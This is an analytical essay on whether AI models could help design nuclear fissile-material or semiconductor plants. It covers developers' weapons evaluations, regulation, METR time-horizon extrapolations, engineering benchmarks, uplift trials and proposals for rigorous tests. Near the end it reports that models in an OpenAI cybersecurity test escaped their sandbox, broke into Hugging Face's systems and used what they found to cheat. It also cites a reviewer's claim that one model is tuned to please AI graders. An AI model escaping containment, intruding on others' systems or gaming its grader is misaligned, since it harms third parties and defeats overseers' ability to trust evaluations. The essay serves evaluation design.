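Anthropic's publications have also narrowed towards chemical and biological weapons. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) still describes its safeguards in terms of CBRN capabilities as a whole. *Section 2* (2026), an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists detailed results on chemical and biological weapons and on autonomy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 labels one of its weapons evaluations "CB", for chemical and biological. The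 card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports weapons evaluations for chemical and biological threats only.

The newest cards contain very little evidence on whether a model could help to build a nuclear weapon. These models may still have been tested on nuclear weapons. NNSA does its work in secret, so a public card would contain little about it.

### What the law asks for

California and the European Union still treat nuclear weapons as a risk that AI developers should address. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model giving expert-level help in making a nuclear weapon. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one of four risks that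 signatories have to assess. Neither prescribes a particular test of a model's nuclear capabilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in the company's Preparedness Framework. The CBRN category includes models that make it much easier for malicious people to design, develop or acquire a weapon or its materials, so nuclear weapons are clearly in scope.

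However, the framework sets no threshold for nuclear capability. It sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. Tier 1 is for models that offer little more than a search engine or give experts minor help. Tier 2 is for models that give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a new biological agent, or could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. A model that gave an engineering team a great deal of help with a nuclear weapon would exceed Tier 1 but wouldn't clearly fit Tier 2 or Tier 3.

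OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation and says it will keep developing nuclear threat models and consulting national security officials. It evidently believes this satisfies both sets of rules. That may well be right if the rules mainly require a company to document how it assesses risks, but then a developer can comply without publishing any nuclear results.

Federal law could also restrict what states do. Princeton CITP argues that the Atomic Energy Act may override state rules on nuclear information because the Act already regulates the same harm. It was writing about an earlier Californian bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from CBRN weapons. A duty to publish a framework seems less likely to conflict with the Act, though publishing detailed results of models' nuclear tests might.

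The federal government has set up its own wider testing, but companies can decline to take part. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release.

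### Is the safeguard for show?

In Matthew Gault's article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a "magic trick" and "security theater". According to the institute's summary, she argues that a model can't reveal secrets it never had access to, which would make the classifier pointless.

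But that argument doesn't cover what a model might work out from public material, as Morland did. The classifier could also be useful even if Claude's answers were all worthless, because a company may want to know if somebody keeps asking how to build a bomb.

Khlaaf's argument about how much protection a filter offers is stronger. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she co-wrote, explains that "safeguards" in the nuclear field are specifically meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Inspectors who check a store of plutonium are monitoring a material that every plutonium bomb needs, whereas Anthropic's classifier screens one possible source of advice, which anyone who already has a competent physicist can do without.

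Critics have also asked Anthropic to state its threat model, including what the people it is worried about lack without Claude. Without knowing this, nobody can say how much danger a 94.8 per cent detection rate removes. If Claude refused to answer, a state with its own weapons scientists might lose nothing. A small group might lose its only source of expertise, but it would probably have no fissile material anyway. Khlaaf was still pressing for concrete evidence in September 2026, by then in response to broader claims about the dangers of AI, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*.

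Anthropic argues for the classifier on the grounds that models are becoming more capable and that a private company can't assess nuclear risks alone. NNSA has publicly supported the work. Wendin Smith, then responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation there, told Axios in 2024 that testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks was a national security imperative. NNSA knows the nuclear secrets and how Claude answered its testers, so its decision to help build the classifier is some evidence that the exercise had a purpose. But it might also have wanted an easy precaution against models that didn't yet exist. OpenAI's framework lists nuclear threat models as unfinished work, so the company has in effect accepted the demand for one. Neither company has published a nuclear threat model detailed enough to answer the critics.

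### Reading secret results from outside

NNSA has been testing Claude since 2024 and has never publicly warned that it is dangerous, but this is weak evidence that Claude is harmless, because NNSA would probably keep quiet whatever it found. Announcing that a model could help with a weapon would advertise it to people who want to build one, and explaining why a model's answers were wrong would give hints about the right ones. If officials would stay silent after, say, 95 per cent of reassuring results and 85 per cent of worrying ones, their silence would raise the odds of a reassuring result by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12.

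Anthropic's continued release of models is slightly better evidence, because the government has ways to intervene. Princeton CITP explains that the attorney general can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the Atomic Energy Act, and that the secretary of energy can subpoena a model's outputs. The Trump administration also showed that it will act against Anthropic when, in June 2026, it ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Anthropic disabled them for everyone to comply. But the public dispute over that order was about the models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. At most, an outsider can infer that officials have not considered any released version of Claude, with its refusals and filters, an intolerable nuclear risk. Officials could find a model acceptable because it knows little about nuclear weapons or because its filters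 work well.

Leaks are not much more reliable, as a secret cybersecurity test illustrates. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner claimed that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official, apparently describing the same exercise, later told Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could have exploited them in that time. A leaked remark that a model had "designed a bomb" would be at least as ambiguous, since it could refer to a fluent summary of public physics or to a design that a weapons laboratory would take seriously.

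The models named in public accounts of nuclear-related AI testing, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all date from 2024. People with the right clearance may know how newer models perform. Anyone else who claims that current models can or can't design a nuclear weapon is relying on general reasoning about what models know and what a weapon requires. Even people with clearance may have little evidence about whether models can design the plants that produce fissile material. The published descriptions of the tests cover conversations and multiple-choice questions, and none mentions asking a model for the complete engineering design of an enrichment plant, a reactor or a reprocessing plant.

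## How models' measured engineering skills compare with designing a plant

There is no published test of plant design, so people often judge models' engineering ability from a chart by METR, the organisation where Cotra works. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human and still be completed by the model at a stated success rate. In March 2023 the best model could manage tasks that took a programmer about four minutes. By late 2026 the figure had reached days, and people may be tempted to extrapolate the trend to designing a plant.

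### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. A program scores the answers, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

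chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. The model completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more. Its 80 per cent horizon was about 4 hours, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Both figures fit a k of 1, which makes the chance of success H / (H + t). On that curve, the model would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks,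 and very short ones.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The lengths of most of the long tasks are also only estimated. Of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

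On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new version are estimates too, so the work-week figure, though more current than the 16 hours, isn't clearly more precise.

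### Extending the line to a thousand engineer-years

Suppose that the complete engineering design of a plant takes 1,000 engineers one year, at 2,000 hours each. This is a round number for illustration and doesn't describe any real plant. The project amounts to 2 million hours of work, so the number of doublings needed from 16 hours is:

log2(2,000,000 / 16) ≈ 16.9

In METR's record, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Another common estimate of the doubling time is four months. Seventeen doublings would take about 10 years at seven months each, 5.6 years at four months and 4 years at 89 days. If the horizon instead starts at a 40-hour week and doubles every 3.6 months, the result is 4.7 years.

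Noise in the starting value makes surprisingly little difference. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers fewer than four doublings, or about 15 months at the four-month rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

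The choice of tasks matters more. When METR replaced part of its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. This alone takes almost a year off the extrapolation. METR calculated the 89-day figure before it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026.

### Why the extrapolation isn't a forecast

The calculation treats designing the plant as one task. METR doesn't count work as one long task if people can easily split it. For example, it treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Engineers also split much of a plant's design into pieces. If the longest piece that one engineer has to do alone takes 500 hours, a model needs only five more doublings, which would take 20 months at the four-month rate.

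This could make the extrapolation much too slow. However, splitting a design adds the work of fitting the pieces together, as with the brewery's larger tank and thicker floor. A thousand agents could each design their own piece well and still produce a plant that doesn't fit together. METR's January task suite doesn't measure how well agents would coordinate, because its tasks don't involve working with other agents.

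By contrast, Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. METR replies in part that the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar, so it expects higher success rates to follow the same path. If so, high reliability would just take longer to reach. On the simplified curve, raising the success rate on the whole project from 50 to 99 per cent takes another 6.6 doublings.

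Naam makes a more damaging objection, arguing that METR's horizons greatly overstate what models do in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. METR expected some gap, because the people it times are new to each task and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, but this would explain only part of the difference.

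The table repeats the extrapolation under these alternative assumptions.

| What the model has to do | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At four months | At seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project at 50 per cent success | 16.9 | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 9.9 years |
| Whole project at 99 per cent success | 23.6 | 5.7 years | 7.9 years | 13.7 years |
| Longest single piece (500 hours) at 50 per cent success | 5.0 | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
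| Whole project at 80 per cent success, starting from 16 minutes | 22.8 | 5.6 years | 7.6 years | 13.3 years |

The answers run from just over a year to nearly fourteen years, and the assumptions about the project matter about as much as the speed of AI progress. They all assume that the trend continues, but Naam says that the 80 per cent horizon in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives success rates by length of task, and these improved quickly. In March its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 per cent of those, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Progress can therefore be fast at moderate success rates while the high reliability that a plant needs improves slowly.

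It is also unclear whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming this. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation was close to the one METR assumes. This somewhat supports the method for tasks of several hours, but the project in the example is 50,000 times as long as a work week, and no data exist for tasks near that length.

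### What the tasks leave out

METR has listed several ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses them as part of its case against the chart. A program can score every answer, so the tasks need fewer value judgements. Few of them require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish mistakes. A model that does the equivalent of two days' debugging on a complex program is clearly doing something useful to an engineer, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But plant design differs from METR's tasks in all the listed ways. A designer has to balance cost against safety and ease of repair, and an error in the foundations may be almost impossible to correct once the building is up.

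An even larger omission from time horizons is the time that physical work takes. A leading-edge wafer spends several months in the fab, so engineers who need the results of one batch before planning the next can complete only a few rounds a year. A new process that needed ten three-month rounds would take two and a half years to develop, even if a model did all the thinking instantly. A better model might need fewer rounds because it could learn more from each one, and it could run several experiments in parallel if the fab had the capacity. Time horizons don't capture either ability, because they measure the difficulty of a task rather than the calendar time a project takes.

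Spending more on AI doesn't necessarily help with longer work either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human achieves more improvement than an AI agent for the same money. METR applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent reduction cost them roughly $2,500. METR tested six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain and newer models may do better, but the result fits METR's earlier finding that agents do well on low-budget tasks and fall behind as budgets grow.

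### Work that a computer can check and work that it can't

A 50 per cent success rate is much more useful when somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance and a program can recognise a correct answer, five attempts will produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. But real attempts aren't independent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts couldn't raise its success rate on these tasks much above two thirds. Even so, quick checking lets a model correct many of its own mistakes, as it did in chip design.

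AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language in 11 days. It had 535,496 lines of code, and a person would need years to type that much careful code. A port is unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the outputs. A company designing a plant has no original to compare it with unless it is copying an existing one, and Intel's experience suggests that even then the documents may leave something out.

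Models have done less well at research. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and the judges may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents could write and run the code for an experiment but did not produce research that specialists would accept.

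METR found the same weakness in other work in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving.

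Developers' training methods probably explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check this way. It cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Even within one company's software work, results vary widely. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent that involved launching them and 25 per cent that involved writing code for its inference and serving systems.

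Plant design includes both kinds of work. Software can calculate whether a floor will bear a tank or whether two pipes occupy the same space, so models may soon do much of this work reliably. But no program can decide whether the client has asked for the right plant, or whether the maintenance crew will find the layout workable. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the reviewer thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one critic's judgement, but that combination would be bad for plant design, where faults may not appear until after construction.

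### Tests closer to physical engineering

Adam Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, asked leading models to plan how to machine a small brass part he considered simple. Most misidentified its shape from the pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the part's features much more accurately, but its plan still had practical faults. Models suggested ways of clamping the part that wouldn't work, and their plans didn't account enough for how a long, thin piece of metal bends and vibrates under a cutting tool. Machinists quickly learn about both problems from the parts they ruin.

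The test used one part and one judge, and the models date from the spring of 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would do, especially since poor image reading was one of the main problems. It is better evidence about the kind of mistake to look for. The faulty plans read like competent ones, and somebody who had never used a lathe might have followed them.

Developers have since begun to report results in computer-aided design (CAD), where engineers build a part as a three-dimensional computer model. Anthropic included a CAD test called BenchCAD in its system card for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra on a later version, BenchCAD 2.1 Core. A good CAD score would show that a model can describe a shape correctly. It wouldn't guarantee that the model could decide how to make the shape out of metal, which is the next stage and the one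 the models Karvonen tested had trouble with.

Other benchmarks connect models to engineering software. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo et al., 2025) set design tasks from nine engineering fields and used simulations to check whether the designs met their requirements. This is a better test than comparing an answer with a textbook, because a design problem can have many good solutions. *FEABench* (Mudur et al., 2025) had models operate a commercial program that calculates how heat, forces and other physical effects spread through an object. The best method produced commands that the program could run 88 per cent of the time. This figure is an upper limit on how often the engineering was right, because a simulation can run without errors and still describe the wrong object.

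Chemical engineering comes closer to plant design because its basic documents describe whole plants. A process flow diagram shows the main equipment and what moves between the units, and a more detailed diagram adds the pipes, valves and instruments. In *AutoChemSchematic AI*, Srinivas, Gupta and Runkana (2025) wrote that existing AI systems couldn't generate these diagrams reliably. They proposed connecting specially trained language models to a process simulator that would test the diagrams. A flow diagram that passes such a test is more than a concept of a few pages, but it still leaves out the foundations, wiring, building and most of what contractors need.

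Question sets in civil nuclear engineering mostly test knowledge. NuclearQA, which Acharya and colleagues published in 2023, contains 100 questions written by specialists, and Hecla's multiple-choice tests of o1 were similar. A model could answer all of these questions without having to design a cooling system, a building and a safety case that are consistent with one another.

Each of these tests lasts a few minutes or hours and covers one part or one type of calculation. They help identify which skills a model lacks. But a team that passed every one might still fail to design a plant, because most of the difficulty of a large project is keeping thousands of decisions consistent for years.

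### From a written protocol to the laboratory bench

Biology has the best evidence on the difference between writing a plan and carrying it out. In the first of the two studies that CSIS cites, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model raised novices' odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol 4.7-fold over the internet alone. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, that odds ratio would mean about 54 per cent of the group with a model did so, or 2.7 times as many people. That would be a large effect, but the participants produced only a written protocol. AISI reported the result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, so the models it tested are at least a year old.

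*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS also cites. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone on five tasks that together resembled a longer piece of laboratory work. About four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core workflow, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

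So few participants finished that the trial provides little evidence about the whole workflow. Even if models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would usually have missed it. The separate tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five. On growing cells, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the group without models, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or some harm.

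The two studies differ in their tasks and participants, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the value of practical skill. Still, they suggest that a model which greatly improves written plans may improve physical results much less. Newer models might produce different results. GPT-5, released in August 2025 as the trial was ending, had a METR horizon of about three and a half hours, far below a work week.

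A model might also help engineers at a chip company or in a state programme more than it helped these novices, because engineers can recognise a bad suggestion. But a mistake in a plant's design may go unnoticed until the company has spent billions on the building, whereas a novice whose cell culture fails loses a few days and some cheap materials.

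## What a convincing test of plant design would contain

A test of plant design has to measure more than the quality of the drawings, because the danger also depends on who receives them and what the recipients can already do. Musheno's article for CSIS proposes six questions that any test of a dangerous capability should answer, and they apply to chip plants as well as nuclear ones.

### Six questions and the distance to harm

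Musheno pictures an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are whatever helps the actor get there, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff and legal authority. A state starts with many rungs in place and a novice with few. A model can add rungs, for example by explaining or calculating something, and the gap between the top rung and the gate is the actor's remaining distance to harm. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

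The picture shows why the same answer from a model can be harmless to give one person and dangerous to give another. But it wrongly suggests that extra rungs of one kind can replace missing rungs of another, when a group without uranium can't make up for that lack by learning more physics.

The table applies the six questions to the two dangers that make plant design important.

| Question | People using AI to obtain fissile material | AI systems that no longer need people |
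|---|---|---|
| What is the harmful outcome? | A working plant that other governments discover too late | A chip industry that runs without human labour |
| Who is the actor, and what does it already have? | For example, a state with some industry and too few experienced engineers | AI systems with computers, money and perhaps robots |
| Which barrier does the model remove? | The shortage of engineers | The need for human engineers |
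| What changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise? | The programme takes fewer years or specialists | Work continues when people stop helping |
| Which constraints and human tasks remain? | Materials, equipment, construction and management | Physical work, and the firms that make machines and chemicals |
| Could the same skill help defenders? | Inspectors could use it to recognise a hidden plant | Fab owners could use it to find faults and sabotage |

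A test of misuse has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, and a test of AI independence has to show what the model can finish without help.

### Why easy tests stop reassuring anyone

Most existing tests cover knowledge or short tasks, because these are cheap to run. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that a model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but passing one doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Developers then write a slightly harder test, and the same argument over what a pass means starts again when a model passes that one.

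The reassurance can also be short-lived. In 2024 Righetti could cite a study in which models did far worse than researchers with doctorates at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. By 2025, according to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models outperformed experts on certain troubleshooting tasks. The two results come from different tests, and the models in the earlier study lacked the tools the researchers could use. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the rate of progress precisely, but it does show that a developer may have little time to prepare a harder test.

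Righetti would start with the test that would convince a sceptic and work backwards. His example is a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory with the kind of equipment found in a garage lab. Hong and colleagues ran a smaller trial of this kind. Righetti wants experts and officials to agree in advance on which result would justify costly action, though he admits he doesn't know whether 5 per cent of participants would have to succeed, or 50 per cent.

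Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains how developers could use tests like these to decide when a model needs more protections. A tripwire is a capability that a developer must have certain protections in place for once a model has it, even if that means delaying a release. For each tripwire, he describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that somebody could run within about a year. Developers can then design cheaper tests of the skills needed to pass the limit eval, and if a model fails one of these, they don't need to run the limit eval itself. Karnofsky thinks that if a model passes the limit eval, the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous capability, because no practical test remains that could show otherwise.

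Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His six proposed tripwires cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research, but not nuclear weapons. The scheme still suits plant design well. The limit eval would require a complete design that somebody then builds, and the tests that are easier to run would cover tasks such as flow diagrams and fault-finding.

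Failing a cheap test is good evidence that a model can't do the expensive task only if the testers can explain why the model couldn't do the task without the missing skill. The models Karvonen tested misread pictures of a brass part, but an agent that receives the dimensions as numbers doesn't have to read pictures.

### Stating the claim and dividing the work

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of something dangerous, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer states the claim, lists the ways the harm could happen, chooses tasks to represent each of them and reports how the model performed. At each step, the developer writes down what could make the argument fail. The paper recommends testing the easiest route to harm first, since a model that can't manage it is unlikely to manage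 a harder one.

The claim that a model can't design a chip plant needs to be more specific before it can be tested. A testable version would be that a particular model, working alone with a written brief, ordinary engineering software and a fixed budget, can't produce a design for a particular type of plant that contractors could build without asking the designer any questions. For misuse, the claim would be that engineers with the model don't finish such a design any sooner, or with fewer serious errors, than engineers without it.

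A plant designer writes a concept, develops the process, sizes and selects the equipment, draws up the detailed plans, revises them when the client changes something, and solves the problems that appear during start-up. Testers should run these stages in two ways. In the first, the model is given a correct result from the previous stage, which shows which stages it is weak at. In the second, it works through all the stages using its own results.

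If a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of six stages correctly, and the chances are independent, it will complete all six only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). When Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for harder tests in early 2025, it too wanted high scores to require models to work out the subtasks for themselves and connect them without supervision.

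### Choosing safe substitutes

A proxy task is a safe task that requires skills similar to those the dangerous task requires. Goemans and colleagues consider a proxy adequate if a model's failure on it means that the danger is not a concern. Such a proxy should be easier than the real task. For example, a model that can't design a well-documented fertiliser plant is unlikely to succeed with a plant whose drawings are secret. A test meant to prove that a model is dangerous needs a proxy at least as hard as the real task, so no single proxy can serve both purposes well.

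**A module of an old-generation fab**, meaning the machines and steps for making one simple kind of chip, is the best proxy for chip plants. It is the only one of the four proxies discussed here that requires the designer to learn from wafers.

Designing **a clean room** would test whether a model can keep a large set of ordinary engineering documents consistent, covering everything from air filters to drains. Many engineers are qualified to judge the result. *EngiWorld* (2026), a set of 1,301 tasks in 26 professional design programs, already tests some of the skills involved, including reading engineering drawings and moving work between programs. But a model could design a perfect clean room without knowing how to make a transistor.

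**An ordinary chemical plant** has pipes, vessels, instruments and safety studies like those of many other large plants, and simulators can check much of its design. In *Context is all you need* (2026), one agent devises a chemical process and another sets up and runs the simulation. The system in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) operates a commercial simulator from plain-language instructions, but it oversimplifies and makes calculation errors, so it still needs expert supervision.

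The most ambitious attempt so far is *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), in which agents designed an ammonia plant from a written brief. In 63 sessions costing $255, they produced piping and instrument diagrams, equipment lists, data sheets, a three-dimensional layout and a study of what could go wrong. The main engineering stage took about 27 hours over two days at the end of October 2026. A person intervened eight times, counting the brief, partly to make decisions the agents had referred back. Their output goes far beyond a concept, but only other agents running the same model reviewed it, so nobody yet knows whether the design is any good.

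**Fault-finding from plant records** tests part of commissioning and operation. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) built nine tasks from a real plant's records, four of them about actual incidents, such as abnormal oscillation in an air-drying unit. The agent could query the records only up to the time the task was set, so it couldn't look up what happened next.

Similar tests for fabs are harder to arrange because fab data are proprietary, as *SemiFA* (2026) notes. *FAB-Bench* (2026) covers semiconductor manufacturing but tests how well a system answers questions from documents.

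### Who should take the test

A convincing test would compare at least three groups: people with the model, similar people without it, and the model alone. The people should include both novices and working engineers, because they differ in how well they can catch a model's mistakes. The testers should assign people to groups at random, or the most enthusiastic engineers may all end up with the model.

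Everyone should also have the same conventional software. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) shows why. Kim gave seven language models data from 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant and asked them to choose among six diagnoses. The models were right 65 per cent of the time on their own, and 77 per cent when they also saw the answer of a simple statistical program. From these two figures alone, the combined system would look like a success, but the program by itself was right 83 per cent of the time.

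Most of this shortfall arose because the models failed to adopt correct answers from the program. In 295 cases the program was right where the model had been wrong, and the model still gave a wrong answer in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the model had been right and the program wrong, the model switched to the program's answer only 15 times. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have given a score of 93 per cent. Kim deliberately chose a program that made enough errors for the models to be able to improve on it, so a real plant's software might beat them by more.

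Another useful group could text a human expert instead of using a model. Karnofsky suggests this as a way to estimate how much a future model with an expert's skill would help. If novices who can text an expert still can't design the module, the main obstacle is something no adviser could supply by text, and a better model wouldn't remove it.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI, and that participants may use commercial models after hours or share information with one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a developer may update the model during the study, and recommends fixing the version. These problems are especially likely in a design project that lasts for weeks. Testers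 could reduce them by having everyone work on supervised computers with a saved copy of the web.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded, after a trial of its procedure with volunteers, that such studies should describe in detail how a model changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power. That is reasonable for plant design, because nobody will pay for hundreds of design teams, and a detailed record would show which advice the engineers used and which they had to correct. But without a comparison group, an observer could easily credit the model with work the engineers would have done anyway.

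### Setting the standard and grading the result

The testers should fix the pass mark before the trial starts. Goemans and colleagues warn that an evaluator under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and choosing the pass mark afterwards creates the same temptation. Experienced teams outside the trial should complete the task first, so that the testers can set a fair mark and confirm that the task is possible.

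Independent engineers should then grade the designs without knowing who or what made them. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) explains why software can't yet replace these engineers. Software can confirm that every valve on a diagram also appears in the instrument list and the three-dimensional layout, but nobody has written down all the rules that let an experienced engineer recognise a layout as easy to maintain. Reviewer agents can fill some of this gap, but an agent running the same model as the designer may miss the same errors.

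Graders make mistakes, and the testers can measure how often by including a human design with known faults without telling them. If the graders miss half of those faults, their approval of the model's design is weak evidence that it is sound.

*Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* calls for shared test cases that report errors, human interventions and the effort needed to repair a design. The last two can be combined into one figure:

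labour saved = 1 − (hours of help + hours of repair) / hours to design it without the model

Suppose engineers need 720 hours to do the work themselves. If they spend 30 hours helping the model and 150 repairing its design, the model saves 75 per cent of their labour. If the repairs take 800 hours instead, the saving is minus 15 per cent, meaning that the engineers spend longer with the model than without it. A large saving could matter a great deal for misuse, but AI independence requires the human hours to fall to zero.

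Where possible, the testers should also build the design or simulate it, as *Toward Engineering AGI* did. An agent must not be able to reach the program that grades it. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat.

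### A worked example: a simple chip process

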